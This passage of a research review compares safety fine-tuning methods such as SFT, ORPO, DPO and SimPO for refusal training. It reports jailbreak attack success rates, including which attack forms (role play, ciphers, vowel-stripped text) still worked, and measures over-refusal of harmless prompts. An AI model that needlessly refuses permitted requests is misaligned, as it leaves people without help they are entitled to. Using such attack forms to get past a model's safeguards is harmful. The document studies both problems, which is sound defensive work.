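| Llama, ORPO | 1.2 (0.2–2.4) | 21.8 (20.1–23.6) | 34.4 (28.8–40.0) |
| Gemma, starting model | 72.1 (67.9–76.4) | 59.1 (56.9–61.2) | 0.4 (0.0–1.2) |
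| Gemma, SFT | 31.0 (26.4–35.2) | 44.2 (41.8–46.0) | 36.0 (30.4–41.6) |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 7.9 (5.5–10.5) | 38.6 (36.5–40.4) | 0.8 (0.0–2.0) |
| Gemma, ORPO | 0.0 (0.0–0.0) | 3.4 (2.6–4.2) | 31.6 (25.2–37.6) |
| Qwen, starting model | 33.3 (28.8–37.9) | 51.2 (49.1–53.4) | 17.2 (12.8–22.0) |
| Qwen, SFT | 7.4 (5.0–10.0) | 35.3 (33.2–37.0) | 62.4 (56.8–68.0) |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 4.3 (2.6–6.4) | 36.6 (34.5–38.7) | 24.0 (18.4–29.6) |
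| Qwen, ORPO | 3.8 (2.1–5.7) | 18.8 (17.1–20.5) | 32.0 (26.8–37.6) |

ORPO had a lower attack success rate than plain SFT on every model and both tests, although the StrongREJECT intervals for Qwen overlap slightly. ORPO also refused fewer safe prompts on all three models, although Nguyen and colleagues present over-refusal as its particular weakness. The difference was large on Llama and Qwen but only 4.4 points on Gemma, where the intervals overlap heavily.

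Models trained with ORPO gave fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals than those trained with SFT. If ORPO had only made the models readier to refuse, needless refusals would have increased. The result therefore suggests that ORPO made them better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones, as far as attack success and string-matched refusals can stand in for H and B. Some of these models are still crude, however. After SFT, Qwen refused 156 of the 250 safe XSTest prompts, which stronger models now handle easily.

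Adding reasoning to the SFT examples sometimes mattered as much as changing the method. It lowered StrongREJECT attack success from 34.3% to 6.7% on Llama and over-refusal from 36.0% to 0.8% on Gemma. On WildJailbreak, ORPO had a large and consistent advantage over SFT with reasoning. For Gemma, ORPO scored 3.4% against 38.6% for SFT with reasoning, but it also over-refused far more, so the better choice depends on whether successful attacks or over-refusals matter more.

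The attacks that worked differed between models. After plain SFT, Llama gave harmful answers to 65% of the role-play prompts. After ORPO, it resisted nearly every prompt of every form. Qwen resisted role play better but was weak against encoded text. Its starting model gave harmful answers to more than 70% of the prompts in cipher and more than 70% of those with the vowels removed. After ORPO, only 16 of the 420 StrongREJECT prompts still worked on Qwen, and 11 of those had no vowels.

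The intervals in the table understate the uncertainty because they reflect only the choice of test prompts. Nguyen and colleagues used a single random seed for training, so retraining could give somewhat different models. They also ran the Gemma ORPO model twice under the same settings on 256 harmless prompts, and 18 responses (7%) changed from refusal to compliance. That change is larger than the difference in over-refusal between SFT and ORPO on Gemma.

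The researchers tested the trained models' general ability with 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. They do not report scores for the starting models, so the results can show differences between the methods but not how much each method reduced general ability. The table below gives baseline scores, in percent, from their later experiments on the models' activations, with a range where they measured a baseline more than once.

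| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 35.5 | 31.5 | 28.5 |
| Gemma | 52.5–55.0 | 41.0–43.0 | 45.0–48.0 |
| Qwen | 55.5–59.0 | 64.5 | 49.5–57.0 |

ORPO generally scored lower than SFT, but the measurements are noisy. The same Qwen ORPO model scored 49.5% in one baseline and 57.0% in another, a gap about as large as the gaps between SFT and ORPO. With only 200 questions, the margin of error is six or seven points either way, so Llama's 28.5% after ORPO could be the result of guessing. Refusals would also count as wrong answers, and a cautious model might decline to answer questions about law and moral scenarios, which the test included.

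### What the unequal training data could explain

Only the two kinds of SFT used the same training data, although Nguyen and colleagues say that they held the data fixed. Both SFT runs used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 BeaverTails prompts. For ORPO, the researchers matched the 4,000 prompts with the full BeaverTails collection, which produced a set of 11,179 examples. The set probably grew because BeaverTails has several answers to the same question, so one prompt can yield several pairs.

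They don't say whether any of the 11,179 prompts were harmless, and nothing in their description suggests that the set included the ordinary instructions. If it contained only safety data, ORPO trained on about 33,500 safety examples over three passes, compared with 12,000 for SFT, and on no ordinary instructions. ORPO's training was shorter overall, at roughly 260 updates compared with 470 for SFT.

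The extra safety data could explain much of ORPO's lower attack success. The missing instructions could explain its lower MMLU scores, because a model straight from pretraining may be bad at following the request to answer with a single letter.

The over-refusal results are harder to explain this way. ORPO over-refused less than SFT, even though it was trained only on safety pairs and the models of Zbib and colleagues quickly over-refused when trained without ordinary instructions. One possible reason is that people had labelled ORPO's chosen answers safe, and a safe answer need not be a refusal. String matching could also have missed refusals with unusual wording. The SFT mixture may have encouraged over-refusal, since safety data made up 20% of it, about four times the refusal share that Lu and colleagues cite.

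WildJailbreak attack success on Llama was 26 points lower after ORPO than after SFT. That is a lot to attribute to ORPO's penalty on rejected answers, which is mild at λ = 0.1. SFT on the chosen answers from the same 11,179 pairs might well close much of the gap, so the comparison needs another run to test this.

*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey et al., 2026) compared six training methods on the same data, including SFT, DPO and ORPO but not SimPO. The data were harmless, but training on harmless data can still weaken a model's existing safety training. With little training, the methods left models about equally robust to attack. With more training, SFT and DPO made models more vulnerable as they became more capable, while ORPO substantially limited this effect. The study tested how well models preserve existing safety training, not how well they learn to refuse, but it suggests that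 ORPO's preference term can matter even when the data are the same.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compared SFT, DPO, ORPO and three other methods. Nguyen and colleagues cite it as finding that ORPO's safety training generalised least. Their own results on WildJailbreak, whose jailbreak prompts differ from ORPO's training questions, are evidence against this.

### Four methods on unanswerable questions

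Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, compared SFT, DPO, ORPO and SimPO by training three models that answer questions about images to refuse when the image did not contain the answer. Because these were not refusals of harmful requests, the trial shows how strongly each method trains a model to refuse, but not how well the model recognises harm.

The test questions came from *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 12,158 unanswerable questions about images. Each one needs information from outside the image, has a false premise, is subjective or philosophical, or is too vague to answer. In one example, the question is why elephants have gathered by the water, which the picture doesn't show. Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. The 28 models they then tested refused 21.3%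 of the questions on average.

Suresh and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples and tested on 900 questions about 176 images that were not in the training set. A judge model classified each response as mainly an answer or mainly a refusal, and separately flagged mixed responses, which contain refusal language but also attempt the task. The table gives the refusal rate in percent, with the share of mixed responses in brackets.

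| Method | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.9 (1.8) | 26.6 (1.6) | 34.7 (2.4) |
| SFT | 87.7 (27.9) | 90.3 (17.1) | 94.9 (17.7) |
| ORPO | 83.9 (33.2) | 87.3 (13.4) | 94.2 (22.3) |
| DPO | 40.4 (2.1) | 31.1 (1.0) | 88.7 (24.1) |
| SimPO | 20.0 (2.8) | 27.7 (1.7) | 38.9 (2.6) |

ORPO's refusal rate was within four percentage points of SFT's on every model. This fits the prediction that the two methods give similar results on the same data, and makes it more likely that unequal data explain much of the gap Nguyen and colleagues found between them.

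SimPO raised refusal rates by only 6.1, 1.1 and 4.2 points, and the 95% interval for the 1.1-point rise on InternVL3-8B includes zero. An instruction before the question to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence had a far larger effect, raising the starting models' refusal rates to 40.9%, 65.4% and 65.0% without further training.

SFT, ORPO and, on Qwen, DPO all produced many more mixed responses than SimPO. Every model that refused more than 80% of the questions gave mixed responses at least 13% of the time, and every other model did so less than 3% of the time. SimPO's low rate of mixed responses may therefore only reflect how little it changed the models. Even if mixed responses count as failures to refuse, InternVL3-2B refused at least 59.8% of the questions after SFT and at most 20.0% after SimPO.

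A higher refusal rate is not always better on this test, because about a third of the 900 questions were subjective or philosophical, and many users would rather get a tentative opinion on those than a refusal.

### Whether SimPO was selective or undertrained

The trial offers no evidence that SimPO had a small effect because it made the models more selective about what they refused. All 900 questions were unanswerable, so the benchmark treated every answer as a mistake, and selectivity could only show up on answerable requests. Suresh and colleagues tested the trained models with one such request, "Explain what is in the image", on each of the 176 images. None of the models refused, including those trained by SFT. This rules out indiscriminate refusal, but the request was too easy to show whether SimPO or SFT is better at teaching models to tell answerable requests from unanswerable ones.

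Several results suggest that SimPO was undertrained instead. One comes from 650 questions in MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images. For each trained model, the number below is how many answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right compared with the starting model.

| Method | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38 | 40 | 70 |
| ORPO | 29 | 33 | 51 |
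| DPO | 22 | 16 | 34 |
| SimPO | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Overall MMMU accuracy did not change detectably for any method, because gains and losses roughly cancelled. But on all three models, ranking the methods by how many answers changed gives the same order as ranking them by refusal rate. SimPO seems to have changed the models very little in any respect.

The earlier MoHoBench experiments, in which Zhu and colleagues applied the same four methods, provide more direct evidence. The chosen answers came from GPT-4o and o1 and acknowledged the missing information, while the rejected answers came from the models under test. To prevent over-refusal, the team mixed in an equal amount of data from another collection. SimPO raised the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 28.92% to 99.62%, whereas Suresh and colleagues reached only 38.9% with SimPO on the same model. The two teams used different judges and training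 data, but this is unlikely to explain a 60-point difference, especially as their ORPO results on this model were close (97.50% and 94.2%).

SimPO's training runs were not unusually short. On InternVL3-8B, for example, SimPO took 2 hours 2 minutes and ORPO took 1 hour 50 minutes. If the models were undertrained, the cause was more likely a setting such as a low learning rate, which would make each update too small.

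The memory figures also raise doubts about whether every method used the same settings. On InternVL3-8B, DPO used 25.4 GB and SimPO used 47.8 GB, although DPO normally needs more memory because of its reference model. Either the DPO runs had a different set-up or the memory measurements are not comparable.

Zhu and colleagues also scored how well the models explained their refusals and how helpful their responses were, both from 1 to 10. Their results for InternVL2.5-2B, the smallest model they trained, were as follows.

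| Method | Refusal rate (%) | Quality of reasons | Helpfulness | MMMU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 14.32 | 6.52 | 5.68 | 42.33 |
| SFT | 98.71 | 3.56 | 6.91 | 41.44 |
| ORPO | 96.89 | 4.27 | 6.74 | 41.11 |
| DPO | 89.47 | 6.75 | 4.69 | 42.22 |
| SimPO | 83.03 | 5.14 | 4.59 | 42.33 |

SFT and ORPO again gave similar results, with the most refusals and the most helpful responses but the weakest reasons for refusing. DPO and SimPO gave better reasons but less helpful responses. SimPO raised refusals by 69 points without changing MMMU accuracy, so refusal rates can change greatly without a loss of general ability.

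Across the two trials, SFT and ORPO produced high refusal rates on every model. The effects of DPO and SimPO ranged from almost nothing to nearly complete refusal. Their results may be more sensitive to the training settings and preference pairs because they lack an SFT term, but the two trials differ in too many ways to prove this.

### SimPO on harmful requests

Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) show in *From Threat to Tool* that SimPO can substantially reduce harmful answers. They built synthetic preference pairs from 2,000 harmful prompts and used them to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Alpaca that had already been through SFT on human conversations. The chosen answers were refusals, and the rejected answers were harmful replies the researchers had elicited from models that would normally refuse. They used a safety classifier to drop pairs in which the chosen answer was unsafe or the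 rejected answer was safe.

Training was short, with two passes in batches of 16, or at most 250 updates. For Mistral they set β to 2.5 and γ to 0.5, within or close to the ranges that Meng and colleagues recommend. For Alpaca they set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.05 and used a learning rate four times as high as for Mistral. The table gives the percentage of answers classified as harmful by StrongREJECT's scoring method. The first row uses held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and the others use separate safety benchmarks.

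| Test prompts | Alpaca before | Alpaca after SimPO | Mistral before | Mistral after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | 10.14 | 0.46 | 16.59 | 11.06 |
| JailbreakBench | 52.00 | 15.00 | 44.00 | 22.00 |
| HarmBench | 34.38 | 7.19 | 33.12 | 16.56 |
| AdvBench | 54.04 | 7.88 | 47.69 | 17.88 |

Harmful answers fell by at least half on all three benchmarks. Scores on three multiple-choice tests of general ability, including MMLU, changed by no more than 0.2 points. Because a small data set and a short training run were enough to reduce harmful answers this much, it is less likely that SimPO is inherently weak at teaching refusals.

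However, the results depended heavily on the rejected answers. When Chae and colleagues trained Mistral on pairs with rejected answers from a different source, the rate of harmful answers to AdvBench prompts rose from 47.69% to 55.58%. That source often produced truncated or garbled text, so the model may have learned to avoid bad writing instead of harmful content. When they trained Alpaca with rejected answers from the same source, though, the rate fell from 54.04% to 13.27%.

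Chae and colleagues did not train a model by SFT on the same refusals, so we can't tell from their results whether the rejected answers added anything. They also did not measure over-refusal, which is a real risk because all their training prompts came from a set of harmful requests. The multiple-choice tests would not detect whether the SimPO models had started to refuse ordinary requests.

A literature search found no trial that compares SimPO with SFT on harmful requests using the same prompts and chosen answers. It is therefore unclear whether SimPO is better than SFT at teaching a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or even whether it reduces harmful answers more.

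## Trials that add DPO after supervised fine-tuning

Researchers have tested DPO after SFT, its usual place in training, more often than SimPO or ORPO. In the trials so far, DPO has mostly moved the threshold at which models refuse, rather than improving their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In some models, it has reduced that ability.

### SFT and DPO on five Arabic-capable models

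Zbib and colleagues did 130 training runs on five models that can write Arabic: ALLaM, Fanar, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They tested them on AraSafe, a benchmark of 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. Four of the models were already instruction-tuned, and all five refused between 70% and 86% of the harmful prompts before these runs.

When trained on refusals alone, all five models refused almost everything after 100 steps, with a B of 93.7–100%. Qwen 7B was useful after ten steps, when it refused 92.0% of harmful prompts and 18.4% of harmless ones. After twenty steps, the rates were 99.7% and 65.6%. Its discrimination between the two kinds of prompt (d'), calculated from these rates, was about 2.3 at both points, so the extra refusals came only from a lower threshold for refusing.

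Mixing in ordinary instructions prevented the collapse. Zbib and colleagues tried several mixtures for each model and selected the run with the lowest B among those with an H of at least 90%. The selected runs had an H of 90–93% and a B of 14–23%. Refusals made up 5% of the training data for four of the models and 20% for Fanar. Two further runs with different random seeds gave similar results, although Fanar's H fell just short of 90% in one of its three runs. The improvement carried over only partly to Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), where H rose in all five models, to between 34.8% and 88.6%.

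The researchers then applied DPO with 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. The table below covers the version in which the rejected answer to each harmless prompt was a refusal.

Zbib and colleagues do not report d' or the criterion, so the values in the last two columns come from applying the standard formulas to their rates. The criterion is −½[z(H) + z(B)], and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

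| Model | Stage | B (%) | H (%) | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | Start | 8.3 | 69.9 | 1.91 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 7B | SFT | 18.6 | 92.4 | 2.33 | −0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | SFT, then DPO | 13.7 | 89.5 | 2.35 | −0.08 |
| Llama | Start | 10.6 | 79.6 | 2.08 | 0.21 |
| Llama | SFT | 22.0 | 92.8 | 2.23 | −0.34 |
| Llama | SFT, then DPO | 31.3 | 96.2 | 2.26 | −0.64 |
| ALLaM | Start | 19.4 | 86.2 | 1.95 | −0.11 |
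| ALLaM | SFT | 16.5 | 92.3 | 2.40 | −0.23 |
| ALLaM | SFT, then DPO | 16.3 | 88.1 | 2.16 | −0.10 |
| Qwen 3B | Start | 9.5 | 71.1 | 1.87 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 3B | SFT | 22.6 | 92.8 | 2.21 | −0.35 |
| Qwen 3B | SFT, then DPO | 17.9 | 86.1 | 2.00 | −0.08 |
| Fanar | Start | 28.8 | 74.7 | 1.23 | −0.05 |
| Fanar | SFT | 14.0 | 90.0 | 2.36 | −0.10 |

Fanar has no DPO row because Zbib and colleagues could not run this version of DPO on a comparable checkpoint. They estimated Fanar's result from the other four models.

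SFT raised d' in all five models and also lowered their threshold for refusing. In ALLaM and Fanar, H rose while B fell, which is an improvement on any measure. In the other three models B more than doubled, so the evidence for better discrimination depends on the d' formula, which assumes equal variance. Qwen 7B partly tests that assumption, because DPO moved its threshold part of the way back without lowering d'.

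DPO changed d' by 0.02 or 0.03 in Qwen 7B and Llama, well within the sampling error of roughly 0.14. But it moved their thresholds in opposite directions. Qwen 7B refused 4.9 percentage points fewer harmless prompts and 2.9 points fewer harmful ones, while Llama refused 9.3 points more harmless prompts and 3.4 points more harmful ones. Llama could have reached similar refusal rates without DPO, as one SFT run with 20% refusals in the data had an H of 95.5% and a B of 32.0%.

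In ALLaM, DPO lowered H by 4.2 points and left B almost unchanged, so the model became worse at recognising harmful prompts. Qwen 3B's d' fell by a similar amount, but both of its refusal rates also fell, so some of the drop in d' could come from the change in threshold.

These comparisons have three weaknesses. The researchers selected the SFT runs by their scores on the same prompts used to report the results, which slightly favours SFT over the DPO runs that followed. They did not train any model with more SFT in place of DPO, so the effect of DPO cannot be separated from the effect of further training. Their refusal classifier also makes errors large enough to affect the results. If SFT made the wording of refusals more uniform, the classifier might have recognised them more easily, which would raise d' without any change in what the model refused.

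### Marking needless refusals as mistakes

Zbib and colleagues also ran DPO with their other set of harmless pairs, which rank one helpful answer above another. Comparing the results from the two sets tests whether marking needless refusals as mistakes lowers B.

Marking refusals as mistakes had no consistent effect on B. When the training file interleaved harmful and harmless pairs, it changed B by less than one percentage point in ALLaM and both Qwen models. In Llama it raised B by three points, the opposite of the intended effect. With the other two file orders, B in ALLaM was 1.4 points lower in one comparison and 3.1 points higher in the other.

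One possible reason is that DPO's gradient can nearly vanish before training has made the refusal much less likely. Slightly raising the probability of each token in a long helpful answer can give that answer a large lead over the refusal, and the gradient shrinks as the lead grows. Zbib and colleagues did not record the probabilities that would confirm this.

One Llama run trained on the pairs of two helpful answers failed, ending with a B of 74.8% and an H of 89.3%, which gives a d' of about 0.6. Two other runs with the same pairs had a d' of about 2.2. A developer who had made only the failed run would have concluded that DPO destroys refusal discrimination. The cause of the failure is unknown. The three runs differed in the order of the pairs in the training file, but the software reshuffled the pairs by default, so the file order did not determine the training order.

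### False refusals in Hausa

The fall in B for Qwen 7B came with a small fall in H. A trial in Hausa, a West African language, appears to offer a better result. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 10,000 harmful prompts and their answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, and human editors corrected 3,000 of these examples. The researchers used SFT to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000, then applied DPO to each.

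A judge model, Gemini, rated answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. In the results below, helpfulness scores cover the answers to harmless prompts, and quality scores rate the language of the answers to harmful ones. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | False refusals (%) | Helpfulness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, corrected examples | 40.5 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
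| The same, then DPO | 11.0 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, all examples | 24.5 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 11.0 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

DPO cut false refusals to 11.0% in both cases, and the reported refusal rate on harmful prompts stayed at 100%. But Gemini rated 94–95% of the DPO models' answers to harmful prompts as low in linguistic quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that models learn to phrase refusals in fluent Hausa from SFT and learn when to refuse from DPO.

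The second half of that conclusion is doubtful because the refusal rate was 100% for every model, including the untrained one. Gemini labelled each answer only as safe or unsafe, so a garbled answer could count as safe because it gave no harmful help. The researchers attribute the untrained model's apparent safety to its poor Hausa, and the same explanation fits the DPO models. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, both DPO models produced incoherent text about the shop, which the researchers themselves marked "no refusal". When asked about a Hausa food, the untrained model and both DPO models replied in Chinese, while the SFT models at least replied in Hausa.

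The DPO models are close to the untrained model in every column of the table. The simplest reading is that they had lost most of what SFT taught, including its needless refusals. DPO may have undone the earlier training, or a software error may have left out the SFT weights when DPO began. The published results cannot rule out such an error. In either case, a false-refusal rate of 11.0% is weak evidence that DPO made the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

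SFT followed by DPO can make a model safer while keeping its language fluent. It did so in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which trains a small add-on to make an existing model safer, whereas DPO alone improved safety but damaged the text.

### Near-perfect training scores and no refusals

The Hausa trial had no useful measure of refusals, but a trial in Brazilian Portuguese had a clear one. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three unsuccessful attempts to teach refusals with DPO to a model of 1.7 billion parameters. The model had been through SFT on ordinary instructions but almost never refused.

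They made two of the attempts on an earlier generation of the model. Pairs from an existing collection did not help, so they built new pairs, each contrasting a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer. A run of 24 steps had practically no effect. A run of 153 steps at twice the learning rate reached about 100% training accuracy, but the resulting model refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts. For the new generation, they tried about 28,000 pairs from other developers, but these did not make the model safer either.

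A model can have high DPO training accuracy and still refuse no requests. The accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began. It does not measure whether the model would write the chosen answer.

DPO software reports a "reward" for each answer, equal to β times the change in its log-probability. In the training record, the refusals had an average reward of 0.85 with β = 0.1, so their log-probability rose by an average of 8.5, which makes a refusal about 4,900 times more likely. A refusal that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing word for word would still have only about a one-in-200,000 chance. The refusals gained probability, so this was not likelihood displacement, but they did not gain enough to replace the harmful answers that the model normally gave.

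The test used only 16 prompts, so a model that refuses 17% of harmful prompts overall would still refuse none of the 16 about one time in twenty. But even 17% would be a poor refusal rate for a safety method.

A further round of SFT on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to benign requests and 1,700 general examples raised the refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful prompts from roughly 1–3% to 97.2%. The new model also refused 9.2% of 184 harmless prompts. Menezes and colleagues did not try DPO after this safety SFT. They tested it only on a model that had not yet learned to refuse, so their result does not show whether DPO is useful for adjusting refusals that a model already gives.

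### More SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning from one start

None of these trials compared DPO with the same amount of extra SFT. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, and also tested reinforcement learning. They first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a light round of SFT on about 3,600 examples in which a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, reasoned about and answered harmful prompts. They then trained separate copies with further SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, using the same prompts and matched compute.

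In the SFT branch, the model learned to imitate eight DeepSeek-R1 responses to each prompt. The DPO branch used a variant of DPO that adds an SFT term for the chosen answer. The researchers ranked the answers in each pair with the same scoring method they used for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning branch, the model wrote its own answers and was rewarded for harmless answers to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without written reasoning, starting from a model separately fine-tuned on answers alone.

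They repeated each method with harmful prompts making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the 2,000 prompts. Each time, they measured resistance to four kinds of attack and compliance with the safe prompts in XSTest. This gives a curve for each method instead of a single pair of rates.

Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best trade-off at every mixture. Even without reasoning, reinforcement learning did better on average than SFT with reasoning. Changing the share of harmful prompts in the mixture barely affected the results of SFT and DPO, so it gave the developers little control over safety. The researchers attribute the difference to SFT and DPO learning from fixed answers, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model try many answers and find ones that suit each prompt.

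The mixture's lack of effect differs from what Zbib and colleagues found for SFT. In ALLaM, reducing refusals from 30% to 5% of the data lowered B from 28.1% to 17.7%. The results may differ because Zbib and colleagues paired every harmful prompt with a refusal, while DeepSeek-R1 sometimes gave other kinds of answers. Adding harmful prompts with DeepSeek-R1's answers therefore did not necessarily add refusals to imitate.

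An earlier and much smaller trial supports the same conclusion about reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Command, Cultivate*, used SFT to train Llama3-8B to reason about safety before answering. They then had it write 16 answers to each training prompt and made 738 pairs from the prompts that got both suitable and unsuitable answers. The test had 210 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, all phrased like jailbreaks.

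| Training | Harmful prompts without an unsafe answer (%) | Harmless prompts without over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.7 | 79.0 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 95.2 | 86.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 92.4 | 91.0 |

SFT reduced both unsafe answers to harmful prompts and refusals of harmless ones. DPO then avoided unsafe answers on ten more harmful prompts but refused eight more harmless ones, although its preference pairs were balanced between the two kinds of prompt. Reinforcement learning avoided unsafe answers on four more harmful prompts and answered one more harmless prompt. The differences between DPO and reinforcement learning are too small to settle which is better, but DPO's result looks like another shift in the refusal threshold.

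### Why DPO gives such different results

The effect of DPO depends heavily on the starting model. The Arabic-capable models already refused about nine in ten harmful prompts when DPO began, so small changes in probability were enough to change their responses to borderline prompts. Manacá almost never refused and would have needed a much larger change to respond differently. But the refusal rate after SFT alone does not predict DPO's effect. Llama and Qwen 7B had nearly the same H after SFT, yet the same DPO data moved them in opposite directions.

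Differences in pretraining can affect how a model responds to DPO, even when standard tests do not detect them beforehand. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compares two versions of a model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, which were ordinary web text for one and text about safety for the other. After the same SFT, both refused harmful prompts at nearly the same rate. Identical DPO on general preferences then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text version and 24.0 points in the safety-text version.

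How the preference pairs are built can have an even larger effect. In *More is Less* (2025), Wang, Chen and colleagues gave six models the same kind of SFT, then ran DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts with answers from different sources. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time on average when GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, compared with 14% when the model wrote both answers and a reward model picked the better one. Scores on general tests hardly differed.

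With GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. The researchers infer that the models learned to recognise differences in style instead of safety. This is consistent with DPO's gradient, which shrinks once the chosen answer has a large enough lead over the rejected one, whatever produced that lead. Matching the answers for length, format or relevance did not solve the problem, so the difference responsible remains unidentified. The researchers do not report attack success for the SFT models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the bad pairs made those models less safe or only failed to help.

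Their advice to use a model's own answers seems to conflict with the experiment by Razin and colleagues, in which DPO on self-written pairs sharply reduced refusals. But most of those pairs contained two refusals. A model that still gives some harmful answers can produce pairs that differ in safety. Self-written pairs are therefore likely to work best when the developer checks that each contains one refusal and one harmful answer.

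Learning rates also vary widely. Zbib and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO, a twentieth of their rate for SFT. *SafeEvo* (2026) used 10⁻⁴ for DPO on a Qwen model, which is 200 times higher. That model gave almost no unsafe answers but refused 34.8% of the safe XSTest prompts. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Zbib and colleagues updated all of the model's parameters, while *SafeEvo* trained a small set of added parameters, which usually calls for higher rates. Within a single set-up, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro found that lowering the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ reduced the loss of refusals. A trial at one learning rate therefore cannot show how much of its result is due to DPO itself and how much to the rate chosen.

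Chance differences between runs add to the problem. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) repeated the same refusal training with two random seeds and found that over-refusal on XSTest, the least stable of its measures, differed by as much as 8.0 percentage points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that a small Llama model's harmfulness score after fine-tuning on ordinary data ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.

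By that standard, the 4.9-point fall in B for Qwen 7B could be chance, since Zbib and colleagues used a single seed for DPO. However, they ran DPO six times on each of four models, with two kinds of preference pairs and three file orders. B fell in all six runs on Qwen 7B and rose in all six on Llama, while H fell in all six on ALLaM. The directions of these effects are probably real for these models and this recipe, but their sizes are uncertain.

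## Trials that change the refusal examples instead of the method

Some trials keep SFT as the training method and change only the examples. Seemingly minor changes, such as dropping one sentence from each refusal, can alter over-refusal as much as changing the method does. Some of the effect that researchers credit to a preference method may therefore come from the training examples.

### How many refusals to include

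Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues introduced the usual recipe for safety instruction tuning in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). Lu and colleagues attribute the 5% share of refusals to that paper and say it often gives safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. Bianchi and colleagues also reported that safety-tuned models could reject harmless requests. A larger share of refusals can make models reject more harmless requests, as it did with ALLaM, one of the Arabic-capable models.

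When Lu and colleagues repeated the 5% recipe, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts but also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. In a smaller Qwen model, the probability of refusing a question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% partway through training.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, tested the extreme case of SFT on refusals alone, as a baseline for their method. They trained six instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models, with a separate run for each of five categories: crime, hate, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. Each of the 30 runs used about 700 prompts. The trained models refused 93–100% of held-out harmful prompts and 18.6–99.2% of harmless ones. Before training, the models refused at most 1.4% of the harmless prompts.

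Much of this was a shift in the threshold for refusing. After the crime run, Gemma-3-4B refused 57.0% of harmless prompts instead of 0.4%, but its d' rose from about 2.3 to 2.7. Both values are rough, because 0.4% is only two prompts out of 500. Kasliwal and colleagues tested only the final model from each run, after four passes through the data. Stopping sooner might have given a more useful model, as it did for Qwen 7B in the Arabic refusal-only runs.

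### Fixed openings and surface words

Including ordinary instructions in the training data prevents this collapse, but the model still refuses some harmless requests even when every training example has the right answer. One explanation is that refusals tend to open with the same stock sentence, which the model learns to produce whenever it sees certain words.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts. Every run used the same prompts and training settings, and only the form of the answers to harmful prompts changed. A larger model rewrote these answers to keep or remove each of two parts, the sentence that declines and the reasons for declining.

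The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful prompts. XSTest's safe prompts and OKTest are harmless but resemble harmful prompts. Partial refusals of harmless prompts do not count as answers.

| Form of the safety answers | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence, then reasons | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
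| Refusal sentence only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Reasons, with the refusal sentence last | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Reasons only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |

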